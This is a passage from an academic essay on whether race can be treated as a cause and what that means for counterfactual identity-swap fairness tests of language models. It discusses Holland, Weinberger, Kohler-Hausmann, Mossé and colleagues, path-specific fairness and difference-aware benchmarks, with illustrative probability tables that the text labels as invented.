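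Several familiar studies fit this description. *Causation and Manipulation III* mentions auditions in which musicians play behind a screen, so that the judges cannot tell men from women, and research on traffic stops that used darkness in a similar way. Neither the screen nor the darkness changes the musicians or drivers themselves. Weinberger explains that if police can see drivers' race by day but not by night, a larger racial disparity in daytime stops is evidence of profiling.

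Marcellesi finds it ad hoc to replace race with perceived race but not work experience with perceived work experience. When a screener has only a file to go on, perceived experience does replace experience, and this does no harm because the screener reacts to the experience the file lists. Marcellesi also asks whose perception matters when many employers contribute to a wage gap. That is a real difficulty for studies of whole labor markets, but much less of one for a single hiring decision.

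His last objection matters more for text. Suppose an employer identifies members of a group only by skin color and pays people of that color 30 percent less. If race cannot cause the employer's perception, skin color must be the cause. The employer will underpay some people outside the group who have that color and pay full wages to some members who don't. Marcellesi thinks this is discrimination by color, not race. The same reasoning applies to an employer who rejects applicants named Jamal.

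Weinberger adds that perception cannot fully replace race in a causal model. Past discrimination may have kept Jones from getting experience, and that lack of experience reduces his chances now. The current employer's perception of him did not cause it. A model with "this employer's perception" in place of "race" therefore cannot represent how he came to have only twelve months of office work.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow took a different approach in 2016. Their lecture slides on that work, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), list the inability to manipulate race among the problems for Rubin's framework, and propose treating race as a bundle of components, some of which can be manipulated. According to Tolbert, the components they suggest include ancestry, skin color, dialect, religion, neighborhood, diet, wealth and social status. An experimenter can then change one component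 and report its effect.

This suits text well, because a tester can edit a name and a dialect separately. But it doesn't explain why an experimenter should change a name in one way and not another. Replacing Greg with Brad changes the same component as replacing Greg with Jamal, yet we learn about race only from the second edit. Weinberger explains this difference by saying that a name is a *proxy* for race and not a part of it. Kohler-Hausmann rejects both the perception and component proposals, arguing that race is a set of social relations.

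### Signals

Weinberger explains audits using the idea of a proxy, which involves three variables: a category $C$, such as race; a signal $S$, such as a name; and an outcome $Y$, such as a callback. Outside the experiment, people in category $c$ usually show signal $s$, and people in category $c'$ usually show $s'$. The experimenter changes $S$ from $s$ to $s'$, as if the category had changed, and observes $Y$. The applicant's race stays the same, but the test still reveals an effect of race because the employer responds to the name as a sign of race.

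Weinberger compares this with the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see whether authenticity raises the price, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The experiment changes only the label, but buyers care about authenticity, and the label affects the price only because they trust it. Authenticity affects the price because of how people value art, so the comparison also suggests that something can depend on social practices without being identical to the signs people use to recognize it.

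Of the replies, this one best describes what Bertrand and Mullainathan did. It explains why a name like Jerome, which tracked race but didn't signal it, was no use to them. But if discrimination requires that the signal be accurate, an employer who rejects a White man in the mistaken belief that he is Black has not racially discriminated against him. Weinberger accepts that this odd consequence may be controversial.

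The method also breaks down when there are too many signals. In 2017 some academics restaged the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with actors of the opposite sex, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. Clinton could still have faced discrimination, because audiences react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. A better test might have had the male actor smile less, and perhaps speak and stand differently too. But as more is changed, we can no longer distinguish how people would have treated Clinton as a man from how they treat male politicians in general. Weinberger concludes that signal tests work best for narrow questions about particular decisions, where the experimenter controls which signals the decision-maker receives.

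A written file is such a case, provided that the tester finds all the signals in it. Weinberger notes that the résumé audit would not have worked if employers could still have inferred race from the applicant's neighborhood or college. Our example file has this flaw, because Greg Baker's degree is from Howard. A model that infers race from the university may treat both versions as files from Black applicants. A small gap between Jones and Baker could then mean that the model ignores race, or that it had already inferred race from the university and the name added nothing.

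### Doing without a verdict on race

Tolbert thinks it reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause, because categories such as "Black" are ambiguous and because racial groups do not always overlap in their circumstances. To separate the effect of race from that of income, a researcher has to compare Black and White people with the same income, so each income level must include both. Such comparisons are impossible where segregation or slavery has kept one group out of some positions entirely.

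One objection is that income is partly a result of race, so a researcher measuring the total effect of race shouldn't hold income fixed. Tolbert answers that the influence also runs the other way, because differences in wealth and neighborhood help create and maintain racial groups. That answer relies on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's theory that a group becomes a race through its place in a social hierarchy. Someone who is also agnostic about the nature of race need not accept it.

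Lack of overlap is hardly a problem for text, because a tester can put any name on any file, including combinations that are rare in real life, and the model will return an answer. The ambiguity remains, however, because "a Black applicant" describes many different files.

In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) defends an account on which causal claims are about what would happen under interventions. Race is difficult to manipulate, but he does not conclude that it has no effects. He takes the difficulty as a sign that a claim is unclear, and suggests replacing it with claims about other variables that better capture what the speaker means. He argues that claims about race as a cause also tend to violate modularity, the assumption that we can change one variable in a causal model without changing others that are not its effects. He would rather study the specific mechanisms that produce racial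 disadvantage, and he still regards causal analysis as central to that work.

In *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, an earlier discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward applies this method to the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring. The claim might mean that an applicant's chances would change if she changed sex and kept her qualifications, or that they would change if the employer believed she was a man. It might also mean that the gap between men and women would shrink if law and custom eliminated biased practices, which is what Holland thought people ought to mean. Each interpretation describes a different experiment, and the results could differ.

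Woodward's advice is the most useful to someone writing a swap rule, who can say which edit the rule covers without settling whether race is a cause. But a clearer claim can also be narrower. Weinberger observes that an employer is free to reject a candidate out of brute dislike, and that a law against racial discrimination therefore has to distinguish such dislike from discrimination because of race. If every claim about race became a claim about a name, an employer could explain a rejection by saying that he simply dislikes the name Jamal.

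### Editing words instead of people

Garg and colleagues addressed this debate when they proposed counterfactual token fairness. They acknowledged that it may be unreasonable to intervene on a person's race and everything that goes with it. But they argued that their own interventions are well defined because they change only identity words in a text, not anyone's actual identity.

The reply satisfies Holland if we choose the unit with care. If the unit were the file, he could object again, since a file with another name on it is arguably another file. But the unit can be the model, and the file is then something to which a tester exposes it. Let $r$ be the file with a blank where the name goes, and let $r[s]$ be the same file with the string $s$ in the blank. The effect of the swap on the model $f$ is

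$$f(r[\text{Jamal Jones}])-f(r[\text{Greg Baker}])=0.55-0.62=-0.07.$$

Both terms are defined, and a tester can compute them. The edit also meets Rubin's requirement, because there is only one way to put a given string in a given place.

The tester has found the effect of a string on a model, which can be far from an effect of identity. For example, one of the substitutions that Garg and colleagues give replaces "Asian" with "American". The edit is clear, but it is hard to interpret as a change of identity, since many people are both.

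Names raise the same difficulty. Suppose a tester is told to change Greg Baker's file to make the applicant Black. The tester could do this in several ways, and the model might respond differently to each. The probabilities below are invented, except for those already used in the example.

| Change to Greg Baker's file | Probability of "yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | |
| Rename him Jamal Jones | 0.55 | −0.07 |
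| Rename him Chinedu Okafor, a Nigerian name | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Keep his name and add a Black alumni association | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Keep his name and add the sentence "The applicant is Black" | 0.64 | +0.02 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the model breaks the rule under one edit and satisfies it under the other three. The instruction doesn't specify which row is correct. Many Black Americans have names like Greg Baker, and the alumni association may suggest an interest in volunteering as well as a race. Tamkin and colleagues found a difference between names and labels, which suggests that the problem is real. "Make the applicant Black" could also mean, for example, giving Baker a different upbringing, or the same upbringing and a different appearance, and none of these edits does either.

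Weinberger's account indicates that the tester can call the −0.07 an effect of race only after showing that the model responds to "Jamal Jones" as a sign of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan's survey is evidence only about how people in Chicago read names. Trying many names would give better evidence, because different signals of race should have similar effects if race is what matters. The tester also has to rule out that the model is responding to something else the name suggests, such as social class. Weinberger admits that manipulating signals offers no new way to separate race from class, since the experimenter has to decide how to distinguish them before choosing the signals.

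Someone writing a fairness rule could try to avoid this objection by making the rule only about words, such as requiring that an interview decision not depend on the applicant's name. This rule is well justified whether or not race is a cause, because a name has no bearing on how well someone will do the job. But it forbids treating Greg and Brad differently as strictly as it forbids treating Greg and Jamal differently. If the rule's writer compares Greg with Jamal because those names signal race, and considers a difference there more serious, then the rule is about race after all, and the writer still needs an argument connecting names to race.

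## Saying what the swap holds equal, and Kohler-Hausmann's objection

A swap rule requires equal outputs on the ground that the two texts differ only in social identity. Holland doubted that anyone could change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law and sociology at Yale, says audits already get around that difficulty. She thinks the debate about changing race missed the real problem, which is the assumption that everything else can be held equal. If race is what most social scientists say it is, she argues, no two candidates are identical except for race.

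### The same diploma under two names

Her article takes its title from "White Like Me", a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* comedy sketch. Eddie Murphy, who is Black, puts on white makeup and goes around New York as Mr. White. A shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral, credit or identification. The sketch has the form of an audit, since it compares how the same man is treated with and without one change. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that if Murphy had dressed and spoken the same way both times, he would have had to pay for the newspaper without the makeup. But she denies that this is what makes the shopkeeper's behavior discrimination.

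Kohler-Hausmann starts from social constructionism about race, the view that historical and social practices, rather than biology, created racial categories. Slavery, immigration law and segregated housing turned skin color and certain names into signs of a person's social standing. On this view, race is the whole system of relations and meanings, and a color or a name is only how people recognize someone's place in it. The same system shapes how people interpret everything else they learn about that person. An experimenter who changes the sign can therefore change what the other facts on the page mean, even though their wording stays the same.

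Suppose a researcher wants a Black and a White applicant to have equal education and gives each a high school diploma. Segregation and the neglect of Black schools have left large differences in average school quality in most major American cities, and an employer who knows or assumes this may value the two diplomas differently. If both diplomas come from a well-known, mostly White school, the employer may make assumptions about affirmative action. The researcher could instead choose an integrated school, but these are rare in some cities, or give the applicants equal test scores, but scores partly reflect the environments in which people grew up. Kohler-Hausmann argues that whichever option the researcher chooses, defending it requires knowing how race works and having a view of what is fair.

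This account fits Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that a stronger résumé helped applicants with White names much more than those with Black names. Employers seem to have given the same improvement less weight when the applicant had a Black name.

A researcher could keep adding information until the employer had no reason to read any line differently for the two applicants. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this would remove race along with the other differences. The employer could react only to a shade of skin or the sound of a name, as someone might react to freckles. Disliking freckles is irrational or unkind, but governments don't have agencies to stop it. They act against racial discrimination because of what the signs of race have come to mean. The researcher must therefore either keep those meanings, in which case the applicants differ in more than one way, or remove them, in which case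 the remaining difference is no longer race.

She thinks Greiner and Rubin's move from race to perceived race doesn't solve this problem. It requires an employer who can perceive the same candidate twice, once as Black and once as White, with nothing else about the candidate changed. If history makes it incoherent to change only a person's race, she argues, it is just as incoherent to change only someone's perception of that person's race. She compares this to measuring how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects some national outcome. Without each country's history, institutions, culture and language, nothing German or Uruguayan is left to have an effect.

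A defender of audits could answer that a résumé is much simpler than a country. Printing "Made in Germany" on a machine and recording what buyers offer is a good experiment. But buyers would pay more because the label changes what they believe about the machine's workmanship, so they would not be comparing two machines that seemed identical except for origin. The experiment measures a real effect of the label and still supports Kohler-Hausmann's point.

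She objects that Sen and Wasow, in treating race as a bundle of components, assume each component keeps its effects when an experimenter changes another. Diamond and graphite consist of the same atoms but have different properties because the atoms are arranged differently. If race gets its effects from how its parts fit together, changing a part may produce a different category with different effects. This objection is serious for large reforms but weak for single edits. Mossé and colleagues point out that a name audit would change what "Jamal" signifies only if it did something like flood a city's job market with résumés from Jamals. The objection is even weaker for a swap in a prompt, because the swap doesn't change the model's parameters and so doesn't change the model's associations with the name.

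### A word that describes and condemns

In her positive account, Kohler-Hausmann holds that discrimination is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept. Thick concepts, such as "cowardly" or "chivalrous", both describe and evaluate an action, whereas thin ones, such as "bad" or "right", do little more than evaluate it. We need to know a good deal about a society to apply a thick concept. On her account, to call a decision discriminatory is to say that it acts on, or helps to reproduce, part of what makes up a social category, in a way that we morally reject.

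Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist could establish that people stop stepping aside when the cape and stick are gone. But she could not tell from this whether she had seen people humbling themselves or just sensibly sharing a narrow sidewalk. To find out, she would have to learn what being a Royal involves on the island.

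The lawsuit over Harvard's admissions shows how people can accept a counterfactual and still disagree about discrimination. The plaintiffs' expert took an Asian-American man who was not disadvantaged and had a 25 percent chance of getting in, and calculated his chance if Harvard had treated him as a member of another group, with his other characteristics unchanged. It would have been above 36 percent as White, above 75 percent as Hispanic and above 95 percent as African-American. Kohler-Hausmann argues that even if we grant such a difference, we still have to ask whether it is a discriminatory wrong. Someone who thinks universities should favor groups that the country has held back will answer differently from someone who thinks they should ignore race.

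On her account, then, audits are valuable and often compelling evidence of discrimination because their design embodies a moral judgment that most people share, that employers owe Black and White applicants with these credentials the same response, and not because they isolate the effect of race. Where people don't share the judgment, the same design settles much less. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs in identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. The experiment is just as well controlled, but whether it shows sex discrimination depends on what we think employers are entitled to expect men and women to wear.

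One reply is that she conflates the question of why a society protects a category with the question of how to tell when someone has violated that protection. History may explain why the law covers race and not freckles, while the test for a violation is still whether race made a difference. Mossé and colleagues take roughly this approach. They treat it as settled which attributes deserve protection, and they claim only that a causal difference is necessary for discrimination, so the Harvard example doesn't threaten their view. But a swap rule that forbids every difference depends on the stronger claim that a difference is sufficient for discrimination, and her objection succeeds against that claim.

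She also concludes that if schools, neighborhoods and names partly make up race, an employer who selects on them is not using a race-neutral criterion. Many people will resist this conclusion. It would erase the usual distinction between disparate treatment, which is caused by race, and disparate impact, which is caused by something merely correlated with race. A filter that rejects every Howard graduate could then count as acting on race, even though it would give the same result for Jamal Jones and Greg Baker. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that the law might distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact in some other way, but she does not supply one. She deliberately leaves open both what race consists of and what justice requires, so a tester can learn from her account what a swap is missing, but not how to fill the gap.

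### Causes and constituents

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turned the objection into one about causal models. Their target is modularity, which Woodward also thinks claims about race tend to violate. The Berkeley admissions data discussed earlier provide their main example. Let $S$ be an applicant's sex, $D$ the department and $A$ the decision. The standard model has two equations:

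$$D=f(S), \qquad A=g(S,D).$$

Modularity lets an analyst replace the first equation and keep the second unchanged. To find the direct effect of sex on admission to mathematics, for example, the analyst imagines that everyone must apply to mathematics and compares the decisions for forms marked "male" and forms marked "female". The calculation makes sense only if sex and choice of department are separate, so that sex would have the same direct effect on decisions whatever men and women usually studied.

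Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that the social status of being a man or a woman is not separate from associations such as our society's view of mathematics as masculine, because these associations are part of what that status is. The relation is *constitutive*, meaning that it concerns what a thing consists of. A cause comes before its effect, as when a rock breaks a window, but the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule are part of the molecule, not an earlier cause of it. If we remove one of them, we get a hydroxide ion, and it would be a mistake to treat its behavior as that of water with one variable changed.

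They give the example of Catholicism. A model might represent being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in the Pope's infallibility. Under modularity, we could then replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. That is absurd, because the Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

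They concede, however, that an experimenter can describe one Catholic, Clara, who never goes to Mass, and see how people respond to her. This matters for text because an identity swap is always an edit to one description. The edit to Clara and the response to it are both well defined, but the experimenter can't conclude that the response shows the effect of Catholicism with the Mass taken out. People who read about Clara still know that Catholics go to Mass, and they may notice her lapse more than anything else about her.

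### What a clean record means

How much of this applies to a hiring decision depends on what people perceive when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, contrast two answers. On a thin view, the observer registers a skin color or an ancestry. On a thick view, the observer acquires a set of beliefs and associations through which they interpret everything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann favor the thick view and cite studies finding that distinctively Black names trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records. They also cite Kunda and Thagard, who reported that people are more likely to see a push as violent when they take the person pushing to be Black. Perceived status also influenced perceived race in another study, where people more often categorized someone in high-status clothes as White.

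Matching two files on a fact can make them differ in how surprising that fact is to the reader. Suppose a prosecutor believes that Black Americans run a higher risk of arrest and reads the files of two people with no prior arrests, one Black and one White. To the prosecutor, the clean record is unremarkable for the White person and better than expected for the Black person. If both files give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the White person is the surprising one.

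The earlier example, in which discrimination leaves Black applicants with six months less office work than White applicants of equal skill and effort ($U$), gives the same result in numbers. A reader who makes that assumption infers from Jones's twelve months of office work that his $U$ is 12. When the swap changes his name to Greg Baker and keeps the twelve months, the same reader infers a $U$ of only 6. The swap therefore makes the applicant seem less able to that reader, even though it holds experience equal.

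A statistician would call this an interaction between race and record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the term because it suggests two separate meanings that then combine. In their view, no one reads "no prior arrests" as a fact about a person of no race, just as no one reads the word "effect" by reading an "e" and then combining it with "ffect". They may be right about how people think, but a tester who records the response to every combination of race and record will have the same numbers under either description. The dispute affects which of the differences the tester reports as the effect of race, not the measurements themselves.

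That choice affects what a study measures. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, treated social class as a rival explanation for their gap in callbacks. But if employers' perception of race includes assumptions about class, then removing the influence of class removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find that researchers often remove such influences without explaining why. They suspect that the real reason is moral, and that researchers choose what to hold fixed because they think it acceptable for an employer or prosecutor to act on class but not on race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to moral reasons in research, provided researchers state them.

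Inferring a lack of discrimination from equal treatment also requires a moral premise. A 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and White arrestees at similar rates when their files matched, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the inference depends on how prosecutors ought to treat matching files. Suppose fairness required prosecutors to give a Black arrestee extra credit for staying out of trouble despite heavier policing. Equal charging rates would then suggest unfairness, and a higher rate for White arrestees with the same record would not show discrimination against them. This goes further than the Harvard example because it challenges the claim that discrimination requires treating matched people differently. Many people will reject the premise about extra credit, but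 rejecting it is also a moral position, and the charging rates cannot show which position is right.

### Which theory of race does a fairness test need?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) applied these doubts to the definition of counterfactual fairness, arguing by elimination that it requires a bad theory of race. Skeptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructionists keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart think that race in this sense arguably cannot be varied for other purposes. They regard the remaining theory, that race is a biological attribute, as scientifically outdated and likely to do harm.

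The second step is weak, because checking a hiring model for unfairness looks like a clear case of fighting injustice. They are also wrong to say that Kusner and his co-authors change a person's race and assume that everything else about the person stays the same. Kusner's definition lets everything that depends on race change with it, such as Jones's months of work. The complaint fits a token swap much better. The worry about modularity does apply to Kusner's definition, since its equations treat race as one variable and work experience as another.

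Kasirzadeh and Smart are more persuasive about the vagueness of counterfactuals. On the theory of the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, the claim that Nora would have been admitted if she had not been Latina is true if she is admitted in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. But someone has to decide which similarities count. A world where Nora has the same grades and different parents may be more or less similar to ours than one where she has the same parents and different grades. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond with questions for developers, covering what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it and what harm their choice might do. The most useful question for someone writing a swap rule is what justifies keeping almost everything about a person fixed except race. A tester who edits a file settles what stays fixed, because anyone can compare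 the two versions, but still needs a separate justification for that choice.

### Colors and shades

Mossé and colleagues offer the most developed reply to the modularity problem. They accept for the sake of argument that race consists partly of things like names and schooling, and agree that we then cannot change race and its constituents independently. But they reject the assumption that both must appear in the same causal model.

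Their illustration is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can explain this by saying that the object is crimson or, more generally, that it is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so a model with separate variables for color and shade would violate modularity. But no one concludes from this that color has no effect on the bird. We use two models, one for shades and one for colors, and state how they correspond.

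The correspondence is called an *alignment*, written $\tau$. It assigns each detailed description to a more general one, so that crimson and scarlet both map to red, while cyan and turquoise both map to blue. An alignment is *causally consistent* if the two models agree about the results of every change. In the simplest case, where both models have the same outcome $Y$, this means that

$$P(Y\mid do(x))=P(Y\mid do(\tau(x)))$$

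for every detailed description $x$, where $do(x)$ means that someone brings $x$ about. Changing crimson to cyan must have the same effect as changing scarlet to turquoise, because both are changes from red to blue. If the bird pecked at crimson and ignored scarlet, "red" would be too coarse a category to explain what it does.

In their account, race is to a person's name, ancestry, appearance and schooling roughly as red is to its shades. An audit changes a detail, the name, and the alignment states which change of race this corresponds to. If the alignment is consistent, the difference between the responses to the two résumés equals the effect of race:

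$$P(Y\mid do(\text{race}_1))-P(Y\mid do(\text{race}_2))=P(Y\mid do(\text{résumé}_1))-P(Y\mid do(\text{résumé}_2)).$$

The abstraction account has an advantage over Weinberger's, which treats names as signals of race and not parts of it. Mossé and colleagues point out that he would have to treat every troublesome feature as a signal, including university and social position, until race consisted of little more than appearance and ancestry. Constructionists who think race is more than that would not accept his solution. Under the abstraction account, they can keep their theory and need only write it down as an alignment.

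This answers the modularity problem. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann had argued that causal models require us to treat race as separate from the things that make it up, and two aligned models do not. But consistency is hard to satisfy. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard" on a résumé changes the applicant's likely race, as changing "Greg" to "Jamal" does, but it may affect callbacks much more or much less. Mossé and colleagues therefore allow approximate consistency, which requires someone to combine several effects into one and decide how much inconsistency to accept. They say both decisions depend partly on why discrimination matters, and they leave open whether any plausible alignment for race is even approximately consistent across settings.

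Even with a perfect alignment, the tester still has to choose which comparisons to make. The people who would really have the first résumé may be typical of their group, while those who would have the second may be few and unusual. Whether the comparison is relevant depends on whether we think these particular people deserve the same treatment. The tester would also have to examine every comparison that matters morally before concluding from a null result that there is no discrimination.

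Mossé and colleagues also answer the claim that discrimination calls for constitutive rather than causal explanation. Suppose Oona's parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. This might mean that they would let her if she were an adult, or that they would let her if society had different norms about what children may watch. In the first case we imagine moving Oona to a different category, and in the second we imagine changing the category itself, but both explanations are causal. Mossé and colleagues therefore distinguish discrimination because of a person's race from discrimination because of how society has constructed race, and do not choose between them. A tester who edits files can investigate only the first, because editing Jones's file doesn't change what a Howard degree means in America.

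The abstraction account therefore still requires the moral choice that Kohler-Hausmann identified, but divides it into parts that the researcher must state: which features belong to race, how to weigh their effects, and which people to compare. Mossé and colleagues largely grant this, saying that their framework still requires normative judgments and that they have not defended the assumptions an audit needs. They disagree with her less than it first appears. They show that race can be a cause in a causal model, and she is right that identifying causal differences is not enough to determine which ones are wrong.

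### Greg Baker of Howard

The swap from Jamal Jones to Greg Baker leaves "Howard University" in place. Kohler-Hausmann would say that the two files then differ in more than race. Many readers would expect a Howard degree from a Black applicant from Washington, but would be surprised to see one under a name that suggests a White man. To explain it, they might decide that Baker is Black after all, or that he is an unusually independent-minded White man. The model's higher probability for Baker, 0.62 against 0.55 for Jones, could reflect either reading.

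With a language model, a tester can find out whether a name changes the weight of a degree by pairing each name with each of two universities. In this invented example, the second university is mostly White and has an academic reputation similar to the first's.

| Name | Howard | Mostly White university |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal Jones | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Greg Baker | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Changing the name shifts the model's probability by 0.07 when the degree is from Howard and by 0.01 when it is from the other university, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the model would fail the first swap and pass the second. The Howard degree adds 0.01 to Baker's probability and takes 0.05 from Jones's, so the model isn't simply marking down Howard graduates. The degree's effect depends on the name, as Kohler-Hausmann's argument would lead us to expect. A tester who had used only the mostly White university would have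 missed this dependence.

These numbers are a problem for the abstraction account. If the alignment assigns race by name alone, both name swaps change race from Black to White and should have the same effect, but one effect is seven times the other. For simplicity, Mossé and colleagues suggest a different rule, which assigns each résumé the race most common among the people who would have it. Most Howard students are Black, so a Greg Baker with a Howard degree is probably Black. Under that rule, the name swap at Howard may not change the applicant's race, and the difference of 0.07 would be between two Black applicants. They also mention aligning a résumé with several races in proportion to their frequency, which would make the swap a partial change of race. The effect of race therefore depends on which of the three alignments is used, even though the probabilities in the table stay the same.

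Their account is more helpful on what it means to keep "Howard" fixed. Holding a feature constant implies that it is separate from race in a model with one level, but not in a model with two. They describe a researcher who dresses both a man and a woman in skirts because dress is part of gender, to compare how employers treat men who break the norms with how they treat women who follow them. Similarly, a tester can agree that attending Howard is part of what race consists of and still leave it in both files. The tester then takes the position that Howard graduates deserve the same answer whether their names suggest they are Black or White.

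That position is easy to defend. The two files describe the same degree from the same university, and neither a name nor a race makes anyone better or worse at the job. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to require equal outputs and to count the difference of 0.07 against the model, without first settling what race is. But that reason comes from a view about what employers owe applicants, which the tester held before making the swap. An employer who believed that Jones's twelve months of work showed more ability than Baker's would object to a rule that kept the model from favoring Jones. The tester might have a good answer to that employer, but could not get it from more swaps.

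## Deciding which differences between groups the norm should allow

The tester required the same answer for Jones and Baker because neither a name nor a race makes anyone better at the job. That reason doesn't apply to every text, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which differences to allow.

### Pairs that deserve different scores

Garg and colleagues illustrate asymmetric counterfactuals with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult and rarely use "straight" that way, so a toxicity classifier should arguably score the first comment higher. A classifier that has to score them equally will either let the insult through or flag a harmless remark.

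The formal definition allows exceptions, because a tester can leave out of $\Phi(x)$ any altered version that deserves a different score. But someone has to know which versions those are. As a shortcut, Garg and colleagues focus on comments that human raters have labeled non-toxic. They reason that a harmless comment about one group usually stays harmless when it mentions another. If a comment is toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about one group, most substitutions will remove what made it toxic, so the scores should differ.

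The shortcut sometimes forbids differences that are justified and sometimes allows ones that aren't. Garg and colleagues point out that a non-toxic comment mentioning "black power" may become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power". And a death threat that mentions in passing that its target is Muslim would be just as toxic if the target were Christian, yet the shortcut exempts it. Their baseline classifier had an average gap of 0.241 on toxic comments and 0.140 on non-toxic ones, but these averages don't show how much of the larger gap is justified.

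Even when a model was trained to equalize only the non-toxic pairs, it also came close to equalizing the toxic ones. The shortcut also depends on a label that separates most of the asymmetric cases from the rest. Garg and colleagues do not expect such a clean split in other tasks, such as rating sentiment. Job applications have no label that indicates whether the applicant's identity matters.

### Listing the unfair routes

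Exempting whole pairs is also crude, because identity can affect one decision in several ways, some acceptable and some not. To separate them, Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, defined a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's group been different *along the unfair pathways*. A pathway is a chain of causes, such as the one from race through work experience to an interview. Kusner and colleagues gave a similar definition in a supplement to their paper.

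*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) sets out the calculation. Let $\Pi$ be the set of unfair paths from the protected attribute $A$ to the decision $D$. The analyst changes the person's group to $a'$, passes the change along the paths in $\Pi$, and computes everything else as if the group had stayed the same. The result is $D_{\Pi,A,a'}$. The decision is fair if, among people who share the facts $W$ that the analyst has chosen to compare them on,

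$$E[D_{\Pi,A,a'}\mid W]=E[D\mid W]$$

for every group $a'$. If $\Pi$ contains every path and $W$ contains every recorded fact, this is the same as counterfactual fairness.

Suppose the screener that requires sixteen months of office work ignores names but gives three months' credit for a degree from any university on a preferred list, which does not include Howard. It rejects Jones because he has twelve months of work and no credit. Suppose also that the analyst believes Jones would have had eighteen months of work and a degree from a listed university if he had been White.

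| Routes the norm counts as unfair | Jones's total after the change | Interview? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 12 | No |
| Name and university | 15 | No |
| Name and work experience | 18 | Yes |
| Name, university and work experience | 21 | Yes |

The screener has treated Jones fairly under the first two lists, where the decision stays the same, but not under the other two, where it changes. All four rows use the same facts and equations. To choose between them, we have to decide whether an employer must make up for discrimination by previous employers, which data about Jones can't settle.

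*Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) suggests that domain experts and policymakers can guide the choice of which differences to allow, but researchers sometimes make it themselves. For example, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states that in the Berkeley admissions data, an effect of gender through choice of department is not unfair. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from certain subjects could classify that effect as unfair, and the method would still run.

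Phenomenal World's essay *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) asks which White student is the counterpart of Jamal, who has a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school. He could be a Greg with the same 3.7 at the same school, a Greg with a 3.9 there if we adjust for that school's racial gap in grades, or a Greg with a 3.82 at the nearby mostly White school if we adjust for the national gap. The essay argues that causal facts can't determine which Greg to use. It adds that the method contributes little beyond our moral judgment, because we learn nothing when its result agrees with that judgment and will change the list of unfair paths when it doesn't.

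The second argument goes too far. People revise any principle that leads to a verdict they can't accept, and the principle can still be useful in the next case. An employer who has published a list of unfair routes is committed to it before knowing which applicants it will help. But the essay is right that the list expresses a moral judgment, which the causal diagram cannot supply.

### Testing whether a model notices differences

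A norm that permits or requires some differences needs a test that detects when a model ignores them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that such tests were scarce and built eight.

Wang and colleagues first sort tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests use questions of fact, such as which of two countries has a larger share of Christians. Normative tests use questions whose answers depend on a value, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests measure associations without specifying whether the output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. For example, a tester might compare the jobs a model gives after "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Wang and colleagues consider correlation tests too vague for judging whether a difference is appropriate. A model that associates women with shopping may cause harm, but it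 must also represent that association to recognize a stereotype.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on equal treatment, so a model that ignored group differences could do well on them. More than half of the 37 were correlation tests. Only three made their aim clear and also required a model to notice a difference between groups. DiscrimEval, the test by Tamkin and colleagues, is one of the 32. Wang and colleagues point out that it assumes people should be equally willing to date someone of any age or gender, which few people believe.

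Their own suite has four descriptive and four normative benchmarks.

| Kind | Benchmark | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | Which of two countries had a larger share of a given religion |
| Descriptive | Occupation | Which group was overrepresented in an American occupation |
| Descriptive | Law | When American law lets someone treat groups differently |
| Descriptive | Asylum | Which religious group had the better claim to asylum from a given country |
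| Normative | Assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful |
| Normative | Remarks | Which of two remarks is more harmful |
| Normative | Affirmative action | Whether an occupation should make more effort to include one group |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid, or who should get, a culturally specific role or item |

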